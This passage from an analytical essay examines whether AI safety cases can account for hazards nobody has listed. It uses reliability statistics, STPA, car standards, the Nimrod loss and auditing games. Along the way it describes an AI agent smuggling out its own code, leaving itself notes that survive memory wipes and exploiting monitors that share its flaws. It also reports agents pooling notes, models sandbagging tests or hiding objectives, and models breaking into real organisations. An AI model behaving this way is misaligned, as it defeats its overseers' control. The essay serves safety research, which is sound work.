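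A good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about the next one. If all n products made with a company's method have been safe, and the assessor again starts from ignorance, the chance that the next one will be safe is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a company that has produced ten safe AI models and no unsafe ones, the chance that the eleventh will be unsafe is 1 in 12. Even this estimate is probably optimistic, because it treats the new product as the same kind of thing as the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini note the common belief that unforeseen behaviour becomes more likely as a design becomes more novel, and say that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

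Twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, thought their basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the doubt was now whether engineers could trust the simulation and the program that judged the results. AI developers have a harder version of this problem. They can easily run millions of tests, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and variations on one prompt are not independent trials.

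After retraining the model, the developer also has to start counting trials again, unless they can show that the new model is similar enough to the old one for the earlier trials to apply.

### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have inspected the design, or know how similar systems have performed, and Bayesian statistics lets them combine this knowledge with test results. To do this, they would normally have to assign a probability to every possible failure rate before testing began. If the tests then produced few or no failures, there would be little evidence to correct a bad choice, and the answer would depend heavily on details the engineers had made up.

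Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement of prior beliefs. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an engineer who is 80% confident that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 and has no more detailed opinion. Infinitely many sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one gives the least confidence in the system after the test results are taken into account.

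Suppose the assessor starts with confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a target ε, and wants to show that it is below a less demanding limit p. In the worst case, good systems are only just good enough and bad ones are barely over the limit, which makes them hard to tell apart. After n trials without a failure, confidence that the rate is below p is at least:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

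In the table's illustrative case, the target is 1 in 10 million, the limit is 1 in a million, and the assessor wants to end with 95% confidence.

| Confidence in the target before testing | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 3.3 million |
| 80% | about 1.7 million |
| 90% | about 830,000 |
| 94% | about 210,000 |

An assessor who starts at 94% needs far fewer trials than the three million the simple bound requires, but has already assumed nearly everything the trials were supposed to show. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* likewise finds that the method can make road testing of self-driving cars feasible if engineers are already fairly confident in the car.

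For a car, that confidence can come from a simple backup system that brings the vehicle to a safe stop. Engineers can verify the backup by conventional means even if the driving software is too complex to verify. The driving software itself provides less confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that nobody can expect software that relies on machine learning to be free of faults, whereas a nuclear plant's protection software might be. An AI developer might get some confidence from a simple mechanism for isolating the model. But the starting figure has to cover every route to failure, including unforeseen ones, so it already includes a judgement about u.

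Conservative methods can also mislead when the records are crude. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can intervene when a car's driving software makes a dangerous choice. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, intervenes unnecessarily twice and misses a real danger twice. A log that recorded only "four failures" would not show how many were of each kind. Salako and Muhammad show that conclusions from such a log can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to be conservative. Many AI incident records are cruder than this, since people can disagree about whether a strange output was a failure.

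### The chance that the argument is wrong

Instead of estimating unknown hazards directly, an assessor can ask how likely the safety argument is to contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation gives the chance of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

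P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

For example, a report might calculate that the risk of a catastrophe is one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader puts the chance that it is unsound at only 1 in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe if it is unsound at 1 in 1,000. The chance that the argument is unsound and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, so nearly all the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

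The chance of a serious error may be higher than 1 in 1,000. One study estimated that medical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Experts have also made large mistakes when lives were at stake. In 1954, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout irradiated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died.

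Ord and colleagues tested their idea on particle colliders. Some people feared that a collider at Brookhaven in the United States might produce a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists calculated in 1999 that the chance was below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, far larger than the risk they had calculated.

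The argument was flawed because it relied partly on the Earth still existing, which anyone making the argument would observe however high the risk had been. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom published a correction in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their new bound on the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden a serious danger.

For the Large Hadron Collider, the main worry was that it might create black holes. A safety analysis in 2008 gave three arguments, each of which would still count if the previous one failed:

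1. Any black holes would evaporate almost at once.
2. If they lasted and kept their electric charge, cosmic rays would already have produced equally dangerous ones on Earth.
3. If they lasted and lost their charge, they would either grow too slowly to matter or would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues praised this structure but did not think it settled the question. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths among the roughly 6.5 billion people then alive, the risk from a flawed argument had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw was only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They wrote that "we really have very little idea" what that second probability should be, and wanted more work on it before the collider ran.

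*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the safety analysis, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. A calculation may well produce such a number, but no human argument is reliable enough to justify believing it.

The same formula shows how an omitted hazard could change the result of the five-hazard model. The listed hazards contribute at most 1 in 2,000. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the list omits a serious hazard, and a 1% chance that such a hazard would cause a catastrophe during the year. This adds 1 in 1,000, which puts the total over the limit of 1 in 1,000, so the safety case fails. If the 1% is instead 0.1%, the omission adds only 1 in 10,000 and the safety case succeeds. These numbers are invented, and any numbers the developer used would be invented too.

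Physicists had some reason to think the probability of disaster was small even if the collider's safety argument was wrong, since most errors about black holes would not imply the destruction of the Earth. Most mistakes in an AI safety case are presumably harmless too. But if an AI developer's argument fails, the developer has no other evidence comparable to the cosmic-ray record.

### Evidence about something nobody has conceived

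All these calculations assume that an assessor can say how likely the evidence would be if an unknown hazard existed. Philosophers of science have doubted whether anyone can do this.

Suppose the company's safety team thinks there is a 20% chance that its list omits a serious hazard. Outside experts search for two months and find nothing. If the search would have found 80% of such hazards, the chance falls to just under 5%. If it would have found only 10% of them, the chance is still about 18%. Nobody knows which figure applies, because that depends on what the missing hazard is like.

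In 1970, the physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony discussed this difficulty as the problem of the "catch-all hypothesis", the claim that none of the proposed theories is true. A specific theory predicts what scientists should see. The catch-all covers countless unformulated theories that would predict different things, so it gives the evidence no definite probability. The philosopher Wesley Salmon later suggested comparing the proposed theories only with each other, which removes the catch-all from the calculation. This works for choosing between theories. In a safety case, it would show whether cyberattacks are a bigger danger than fraud, but not how much the list of hazards leaves out.

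In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was between 20 and 40 million years old, roughly a hundredth of its true age. Ord and colleagues use this as an example of a theory that failed because it left out radioactivity, which keeps the Earth warm but had not yet been discovered. When Kelvin estimated in 1862 how long the Sun would keep shining, he did allow for "sources now unknown to us", but he had no way to work out how likely such sources were.

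The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though those theories fitted the evidence of the time as well as the ones they believed. He calls these theories unconceived alternatives. His argument suggests that in a young science, nobody should assign a near-zero probability to the catch-all hypothesis that the truth is something no one has thought of. The argument relies on past failures, so it does not need to describe the next one. But the history of physics and biology does not provide a rate of such failures that an AI developer could apply to its next model.

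Long runs of representative trials avoid the catch-all problem, because the chance of n clean trials at a failure rate of p is (1 − p)ⁿ whether the failures would come from known or unknown hazards. The problem returns when developers cannot run such trials and must rely on searches, inspections and arguments instead, which is usually the case for a catastrophe that could happen only once.

If the searchers found 16 of 20 flaws that the developer had planted in a model, that would be a reason to prefer the 80% figure to the 10% one. But the test has the same limit as testing a filter on secret methods, because somebody already knew about the flaws.

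### Leaving room for surprise

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø gave a partial answer in 2013 with a theory of how people should change their beliefs when they become aware of something new. Under their rule, the probabilities of the old possibilities shrink to make room for the new one but stay in the same proportions to one another.

Suppose a team believes that if its model causes a catastrophe, there is a 60% chance it will be through a biological weapon and a 40% chance it will be through a cyberattack. The team then discovers a third route and gives it 25%. The first two fall to 45% and 30%, so a biological weapon is still one and a half times as likely as a cyberattack.

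A 2017 paper considers people who expect to discover things they cannot yet imagine. Such people can still have consistent preferences. They might pay for insurance that covers any cause of loss, or choose a plan that is easy to reverse. From enough such choices, an economist could infer how likely they think an unimagined outcome is, and how good or bad they expect it to be. So a person can have a coherent probability for "something I have not thought of" without being able to describe it.

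However, a developer whose choices imply a u of 1 in a million can be as coherent as one whose choices imply 1 in 10, and the theory gives no way to tell which of them is right.

Katie Steele, Orri Stefánsson and other philosophers have also challenged the rule about proportions, because a discovery can change how likely the old possibilities are relative to one another. This seems a serious problem for AI. When OpenAI learned that its agents would pool their discoveries, it had a new hazard to add to its list, and an old one, escape, also looked more likely compared with the others. A missing hazard can therefore affect the p terms as well as u, so a developer should not expect to correct its total just by adding a line for that hazard.

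### Is a guess better than silence?

Collman and colleagues want a published guess at u. The best argument for publishing one is probably that leaving u out of the sum has the same effect as setting it to zero, and almost nobody believes it is zero.

If a developer stated that u was 1 in 5,000, outsiders could ask why it was not 1 in 500, and check whether the safety case would still hold if it were. They could also look for inconsistencies, and ask the developer to explain, for example, why it gave the same figure for a minor update and for a model trained with ten times the computing power. But the figure would be evidence about the model only if the developer had shown good judgement about such probabilities before. Otherwise it would only be evidence of what the developer believed, or wanted others to believe.

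Part of that judgement can be tested. Ord and colleagues suggest checking a risk estimate against any predictions it implies about smaller, more common accidents. For example, a developer could predict how many new types of failure users will find in the first three months after a release. If it kept predicting five and users kept finding 20, its figure for catastrophic surprises would deserve little trust. Accurate predictions would be only weak evidence that the figure is right, because a catastrophe may not resemble a small failure.

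Safety engineers have argued about this for decades. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that some practitioners they respected were "dead set against" assigning probabilities to design faults. These practitioners thought it wasted effort and tempted people to deceive themselves. Littlewood and Strigini replied that calling one way of building software safer than another is already a claim about how often accidents happen. They also see it as a benefit of the method when a calculation shows that engineers have little reason to be confident in a system.

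AI developers also have no settled practice to copy. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that most AI risk management standards were written for narrow systems, before frontier models arrived.

Guessing the probability of unidentified hazards seems better than giving no number, as long as a developer can't use the guess to meet the limit. A company under commercial pressure could choose 1 in 3,000 for u in the five-hazard model and meet the limit without having learned anything. British nuclear guidelines, which Littlewood and Strigini cited in 1993, dealt with a similar temptation by not letting anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good its test results were.

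A regulator could set a default value for u in the same way, and allow a lower one only if the developer had evidence for it. With a default of 1 in 1,000, the five-hazard safety case would fail until the company produced that evidence. The default would also be a guess, but at least the company would not have chosen it.

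## Can a safety case cover hazards nobody has listed?

Even if nobody can measure u, the risk from unidentified hazards, a developer can try to reduce it or show that it does not matter. The developer can search harder for missing hazards, argue that its model is too weak to do great harm by any route, or contain failures whatever their cause. It can also have people attack the safety case, and test the case's methods on flaws that the methods' designers did not know about.

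### A more systematic search

Engineers have better ways to find hazards than asking a room of experts what might go wrong, but few AI developers seem to use them. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems, and that frameworks for anticipating misuse remain immature.

One candidate is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers already use in aviation, rail and defence. Many older methods start from a component that breaks. STPA starts from the idea that accidents happen when something loses control of a process, so it can find dangers in a system whose parts all work as designed. The analysis has four stages:

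1. List the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, including people, teams and software.
3. For each control action, ask whether it could be dangerous to omit it, to take it at all, to take it at the wrong time, or to continue it for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out why each of these might happen.

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius applies the method to a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to smuggle out its code. The safety team can shut the agent down, so in the third stage Mylius considers the possibility that the team detects a theft attempt but acts too late. In the fourth stage, he suggests how this could happen even though nothing has broken. Managers want urgent research finished, security staff lack the authority to overrule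 them, and the team persuades itself that closer monitoring will be enough.

In another of Mylius's scenarios, the agent makes small changes to files it is allowed to edit, leaving itself notes that survive when the company wipes its memory. In May 2026, about a year after Mylius first published his analysis, OpenAI's agents similarly left notes for each other on a shared internal service. A developer that had taken his scenario seriously might have watched that service more closely. But his agent was writing to itself, and his published examples don't include hundreds of agents working together.

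Mylius found several causes of failure that an earlier safety case sketch for the same agent had not made explicit. The comparison is weak because the sketch was never meant to be exhaustive. He also cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of its services. They found defects, and catching these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

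STPA seems best at finding hazards that somebody would recognise once prompted, and unexpected ways a safeguard could fail. It can find a hazard that nobody has thought of if it comes from an interaction between things on the diagram. But analysts cannot ask about a connection they have not drawn. Mylius also took his 18 hazards from an existing threat model and followed only one of them through the later stages. If that threat model had left out a type of catastrophe, the later stages would probably not have revealed it.

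### Unknown situations on the road

ISO 21448, a car safety standard published in 2022, deals directly with unknown dangers. It covers harm from a driving system that works as designed but meets a situation the design can't handle, such as low sun dazzling a camera. It sorts situations by whether they are safe and whether the engineers know about them.

The engineers deal with known unsafe situations by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive. They look for unknown ones with long road tests, randomised simulations and studies of what might confuse the sensors, and can then work on those they find. The standard does not require them to find every unsafe situation, but they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

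UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires makers of autonomous vehicles to write a safety case. It lists many hazards and common mistakes for them to consider, and requires them to keep checking their assumptions after release. Suppose a safety case assumes that a car will fail to detect a pedestrian at most once in a million miles. If the cars on the road fail more often than that, the maker learns that its argument is wrong, perhaps before anyone is hurt.

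Lists of this kind help with hazards that the developer has missed but other people know about. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. American investigators found that the design of the driving software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, even though drivers know that people do this.

AI developers could copy the post-release checks used for cars by tracking how often a model does something that contradicts the safety case. The search for unknown situations is harder to copy. A car is built for one task, does most of its harm by crashing, and can be restricted to certain roads and weather. A general-purpose model has no such limits, so its developer can't easily tell how much of the range of possible situations the search has covered.

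### Too weak to do harm by any route

A developer does not have to list every route to catastrophe if its model cannot complete any of them. For example, we can know that a chess program won't cause a pandemic without listing hazards. This is the broadest kind of inability argument, and for a weak model it can cover even hazards nobody has thought of.

Most inability arguments for frontier AI show only that a model fails tests based on listed hazards. The two main claims in the cyber safety case that Barrett and colleagues examined are that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of novel ones. Unlisted attack routes fall under the second claim, which seems weaker. Feakins and colleagues object that it rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough.

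To cover every route to catastrophe, the developer needs to find something that all of them require. Suppose no AI system could cause a catastrophe without carrying out a plan over several days, and tests showed that the model always lost track within an hour. The developer could then rule out catastrophe without knowing what the plan would be. But the developer would have to be right that every route needs such a plan, and that nothing could make up for the model's weakness. A person might keep the plan on track, or a program might divide it into hundreds of short tasks.

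This argument gets weaker as models improve, and can do so quickly. Suppose there are 100 possible routes to catastrophe, each requiring five different abilities, and a model has each ability with probability q. The expected number of routes it could complete is 100 × q⁵.

| Chance that the model has any given ability | Expected number of routes it could complete |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03 |
| 40% | 1 |
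| 60% | 8 |
| 80% | 33 |

When q doubles from 20% to 40%, the expected number of routes rises 32-fold. These numbers are invented, but the pattern would be similar for any catastrophe that requires several abilities at once. A developer that had safely relied on its models' inability for years could find that the argument no longer holds within one or two generations of models.

A developer may not notice exactly when an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities, stops working. Anthropic's inability argument had already failed by the time its biology tests became inconclusive, although nobody had shown that the models were dangerous.

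A developer can also limit what a capable model can affect. If a model's only output is a mathematical proof, and a simple program checks the proof and reports whether it is valid, the model has few ways to do harm, even if it is very capable. Most customers want a model that can write freely, browse the web and run code, and each of these abilities makes the safety argument harder to defend.

### Containing failures nobody predicted

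Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. An engineer can work towards this goal through defence in depth, as in a nuclear plant, without knowing what the failure will be. For an AI agent, the layers might include an isolated network, limited permissions, a second model that monitors its actions, human review and a way to shut the agent down.

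This strategy probably protects against unforeseen hazards better than the other four. A cap on an agent's spending limits the loss whether the agent was tricked, made a mistake or pursued a goal of its own. If one layer fails unexpectedly, the others can also compensate.

Staged release limits the harm while the developer watches for surprises. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations. A trial with 1,000 users who each have 20 conversations a day for 30 days produces 600,000 conversations. The problem has about a 45% chance of occurring at least once in that trial, though someone would still have to recognise it. If the developer then opened the model to ten million similar users, the problem would occur about 200 times a day.

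Staged release works best for hazards that appear early and do damage slowly. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, but only after noticing a reason to, and Anthropic took up to three months to find that its models had broken into real organisations. If a company publishes a model's weights, it can't recall downloaded copies. Staged release also offers little protection against a model that behaves well until it has wide access.

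### One cause, several broken layers

Safeguards look most impressive when engineers multiply their failure rates together. If three layers each fail once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts. But layers often share a weakness. Let p be the chance that any one layer fails, and β the share of those failures whose cause defeats every layer at once. For n layers, the chance that they all fail is roughly:

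βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

The table uses p = 1 in 100 and compares independent layers with layers that share a tenth of their failures.

| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 1,000 |

After the second layer, almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, and further layers of the same kind are nearly useless.

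In 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation around some cables. The plant had several emergency cooling systems, but their cables ran close together, and the fire disabled all of those systems on one reactor. Operators kept the core cool with pumps intended for other purposes.

AI safeguards can share causes of failure in less visible ways. In the system that Mylius analysed, one monitor is a second copy of the agent it monitors. If a flaw in training made the agent willing to steal code, the same flaw might make the monitor willing to overlook the theft. The safeguards do have some variety, because a weaker but trusted model also monitors the agent and a human auditor checks suspicious work. However, all of these layers depend on managers being willing to stop the agent when an alarm is raised, so commercial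 pressure on the managers could defeat every layer at once.

A capable agent makes the calculation even less reliable, because it may search for a weakness that the layers have in common. Developers can respond by making the layers as different as possible, for example with a monitor from another company, permissions enforced by ordinary software, and a security team that doesn't report to the head of research. But they can't be sure they have found every shared cause of failure, so part of u reappears in β.

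### An aircraft that was "safe anyway"

A developer may have no safeguard against a danger that its safety case overlooked. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. According to *The Nimrod Review*, BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

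The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft took nearly four years to produce, ending in March 2005, and cost more than £400,000. In his 2009 official review, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, Charles Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". Many of the people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

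The fire risks came from a duct carrying very hot air and from a modification for in-flight refuelling. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a competent safety case would have identified these risks and prevented the loss. So the hazard was foreseeable, but the people who were supposed to look for it thought they already knew what they would find.

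People who expect to confirm that an aircraft is safe will probably miss more than people who suspect that it isn't, so their failure to find a hazard is weaker evidence that u is small. Barrett and colleagues give an example of how the same mistake could happen with AI, in which a team cites a test as proof that a model lacks an ability, then notices that the test's designers had assumed AI systems lacked it. The Nimrod also shows that appointing an independent adviser is not enough by itself.

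Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and Safety Cases*, blamed a culture of "paper safety", in which people produced large documents instead of making anything safer. His other criticisms included obscure language, too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, and audits that checked only the process. His review had recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", presumably so that the people writing them would look for danger. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but not that one, according to *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), a presentation by the UK's military aviation regulator, the MAA.

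### Arguing that the system is unsafe

Some engineers achieve much the same thing without changing the name. In eliminative argumentation, they write down every reason to doubt a safety case and then try to remove each one. The software company BlackBerry QNX asks its engineers to argue that their system is unsafe. Its *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* says this makes good use of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence for what one is already trying to show.

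The method treats each reason for doubt as a defeater. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) describes three types of defeater, all of which can apply to the five-hazard model.

- A rebutting defeater contradicts a claim. Someone shows that the model can cause a catastrophe.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. The safety team ran its tests on an older version of the model.
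- An undercutting defeater leaves the evidence alone but breaks the inference. All five hazards are under control, but there is a sixth.

Their example is the keypad of a medical device. They identify three design errors that could make users enter the wrong number, such as ambiguous markings on the keys. The argument relies on the rule that if the designers have dealt with all the identified errors, the keypad is safe. They note beside this rule that the designers may not have identified every error. Recording this doubt makes the claim of completeness explicit, so somebody has to defend it.

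One way to measure confidence in a safety case is to count defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. If a team has identified six and eliminated four, its confidence is "four out of six", written 4|6. This is called a Baconian probability, after the philosopher Francis Bacon, but it is not a fraction and has little or nothing to do with how likely the claim is to be true. A team that reaches 6|6 has answered every doubt it thought of, but if a reviewer raises a seventh, the score becomes 6|7. The score therefore shows how many of the known doubts remain and does not account for any that nobody has raised.

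Goodenough and colleagues accept that people can always find more reasons for doubt, and that newcomers to the method find this disturbing. In practice, a team stops looking when it thinks no credible doubts remain. That is reasonable for a keypad, because people have used keypads for decades and know how they fail. A team assessing a new frontier model has much less experience on which to base that judgement.

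### Who should look for the doubts

Barrett and colleagues think developers who write their own safety cases are likely to reason towards the answer they want. They suggest dividing the work as a court does, where the defence lawyer does not have to be impartial because a prosecutor argues the other side. A team with varied expertise first criticises its own argument, partly by imagining that the safety case has failed and asking why. Colleagues who did not work on the argument then challenge it, and finally outsiders do. The team revises the argument after each round.

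OpenAI's dissent reports are an example of the middle stage. Such challengers should be good at finding hazards that the developer overlooked and safeguards that will not work as planned. They may be less useful for finding hazards that nobody has thought of, because they have read the same research as the developer. The paper's checklist is meant to counter this. Its example of how a team might look beyond the obvious is to include at least one threat that nobody discusses in the literature.

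To satisfy the checklist's item on unknown unknowns, a developer only has to acknowledge that some risks are unpredictable. The example answer describes the limits of the evidence and sets up a plan to monitor for unforeseen risks. This is honest and useful, but a developer could satisfy the item without knowing anything about the size of u.

The assurance method that Barrett and colleagues adopted is stricter. If a team can neither confirm nor refute a doubt about one part of the argument, that part counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, including the claim that the system is safe. The possibility of a missing hazard seems to be such a doubt. A team can avoid this result by classing it as a residual doubt, but residual doubts are supposed to be minor, and calling this one minor means claiming again that the hazard list is complete.

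They also tried using AI models as judges, having 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini estimate how likely each doubt was to hold up. They then gave the copies a summary of the group's answers and had them estimate again if the answers differed too much. The estimates were 67% for the doubt that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down, and 19% for the doubt that models scheme to get around fine-tuning. Ten runs of the procedure gave similar results.

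But fifty copies of one model may give consistent answers that are all wrong, because they presumably share most of their blind spots, just as safeguards can share a cause of failure. The copies were better calibrated than a forecasting site on a selected set of questions, but those questions were about events whose outcomes are now known. Nobody can yet check the estimates for the safety case in that way.

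### Planted flaws

Attackers and reviewers can show that a safety case has a gap, but when they find nothing, nobody knows how good their search was. Keeping some known problems secret, as Joe Collman suggests, is one way to find out. One group gives a model a flaw, and another group tries to find it without being told what it is.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues had teams search a model for a hidden objective, an exercise researchers call an auditing game. Later that year, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* applied the same approach to models that deliberately do badly on tests. Both flaws would matter a great deal to a safety case, because a model with either one might pass ordinary tests and still be dangerous.

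An auditing game is more informative if some of the models have no planted flaw. Auditors who know that a flaw exists can keep looking until they find something suspicious, and almost any large model does something suspicious. Suppose two teams each examine ten flawed models and ten clean ones. Both teams flag nine of the flawed models, but the first team also flags one clean model, and the second flags six. If a new model has a 20% chance of a similar flaw, a flag from the first team raises that to 69%, while a flag from the second raises it only to 27%.

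The organisers also need to vary how much the auditors can see. A developer's own staff can examine the training data and the model's internal workings, while an outside assessor may only be able to ask the model questions. If auditors succeed with full access, a regulator learns little about what outsiders could find. If researchers planted the flaw by adding documents to the training data, auditors might find it by reading those documents, a shortcut that would not exist for a flaw that arose by accident.

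Like any test on withheld problems, an auditing game only measures how well people find flaws that somebody else has thought of. Emergent misalignment would probably have made an excellent test in 2024, but nobody could have planted it deliberately before discovering it. Still, auditors who fail to find the planted flaws are not justified in claiming that a model is free of stranger ones.

### Understanding a model well enough to notice

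Evan Hubinger's understanding-based evaluations would test how well a developer understands its model, without requiring anyone to choose a flaw first. A developer that passed would have an answer to the problem of unlisted hazards, because it would notice a dangerous goal or ability that it hadn't named beforehand.

There is no settled way to test whether a developer understands its model well enough to cover unlisted hazards. The developer could be required to predict what the model will do in unusual situations, such as after training on a strange set of examples, and then run the experiment. Correct predictions would be evidence that the developer understands the model, and wrong ones would show where it doesn't. By that standard, researchers did not understand models well in early 2025, since the results on emergent misalignment highly surprised them. The later finding that distance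 from the training examples partly predicts the harmful answers looks like a small step forward.

A developer could also do well on such a test by learning to predict the kinds of experiment that examiners like to run, and still know nothing about how the model would behave with far more power or access than any experiment allowed. Hubinger worried about this kind of gaming. His proposal describes the evidence that a safety case needs, but developers cannot yet supply it.

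### What safety engineers objected to in 2026

In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues, from the University of York, argued that AI researchers had adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. They objected to the reliance on tests at release, and pointed out that in other industries work on a safety case starts at the design stage and continues until the system is retired, so that the people writing it can still change the system when they find a problem.

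Safety engineers prefer to eliminate a hazard, and reduce its risk only if they can't. Elimination could also help with hazards nobody has listed. If a developer could remove dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, that would close every route to harm that depended on the knowledge, including routes nobody had thought of. Filters added later have to recognise each dangerous request. Feakins and colleagues doubt that developers can remove such knowledge completely, because there is too much data, but even partial removal might protect against some hazards that the safety case does not list.

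They also want someone to take responsibility for the risk that remains. In British practice, the owner of a risk has to reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. They point out that this standard is hard to apply if the harm might be extinction, because its severity seems to be infinite. It is also hard to apply to u, because an owner who does not know how much a measure would reduce the risk cannot say whether it is worth the cost.

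The warning about paper safety seems justified. Ryan Greenblatt had already argued that safety cases could be bad for clear thinking, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. The Nimrod example supports both sides, since the safety case was written when the aircraft was already in service, and its writers started from the conclusion that it was safe.

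But their example has the gap that a hazard list always leaves. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They support this claim by examining two hazards: a model that pretends to share its developers' goals and a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. They present the example as a basic illustration, so it would be unfair to judge it as a finished safety case. Still, a reader could accept everything in it about both hazards and have no reason to believe the top claim.

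Feakins, Habli and Morgan were more cautious in an earlier paper, *What's Your Context* (2025), about general-purpose AI in settings such as clinics and cars. They acknowledged that these models can be too complex for established assurance methods. Habli, Hawkins and Paterson (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, propose a safety case for the whole system in its setting, whether the AI inside it is narrow or general. This should catch more hazards that arise between a model and its surroundings, but it will probably work better for a hospital assistant than for a model that anyone can use for anything.

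### When known problems are enough

A safety case that covers only known hazards can be good enough if something else limits the harm from unknown ones. For a weak model, that can be its lack of ability. For a stronger one, it can be tight restrictions on what the model can reach, as long as people would notice any failure early and could reverse the damage. An earlier model's long record can also help if the new model differs little from it and will do the same work.

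For the five-hazard model, u has to be at most 1 in 2,000 for the year. Suppose the company thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that the model will fail seriously in some way that is not on its list. Its safeguards would then have to prevent 99 out of 100 such failures from becoming a catastrophe. The company could test this by staging failures that its security team does not expect. But the 99 in 100 figure would also have to account for a cause that defeats several safeguards together and for a model that tries to get past them.

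This seems achievable for a model that works on an isolated network for a few hundred trained employees. It does not seem achievable for a much more capable model with internet access and millions of users, because such a model could do irreversible harm in ways that no test has explored. A better list of hazards would reduce that risk but could not show that it was low enough. Since a safety case applies only to a particular use, the company might be able to justify using a model on an isolated network years before it could justify giving one internet access and millions of users.

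## Would a pause reduce what is unknown?

A company that can't make a safety case for a more powerful model could pause, but waiting alone doesn't make the model safer. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the next model will cause a catastrophe through a hazard nobody has listed. If the company trains the same model a year later, with the same safeguards and the same knowledge, the chance is still 2%. A year without that risk has some value, but people still face the risk afterward. To lower u, the risk from unidentified hazards, somebody has to use the year to find missing hazards or build safeguards that would contain them.

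Supporters of a pause expect safety researchers to catch up during it. Critics expect less careful developers to catch up instead.

### Can researchers learn enough from existing models?

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would damage safety research. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they observe it, correct it and try again. During a pause, researchers could test their ideas only on models at or below GPT-4's level, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. She also put the burden of proof on supporters of a pause, because governments don't halt most new technologies.

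Her evidence came from the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when safety researchers had no general-purpose model to study. They developed theories and ran small experiments, but she thought this work achieved little and spread some misleading ideas. She feared that a pause would bring back those conditions, and that plausible speculation would become orthodoxy because nobody could test it.

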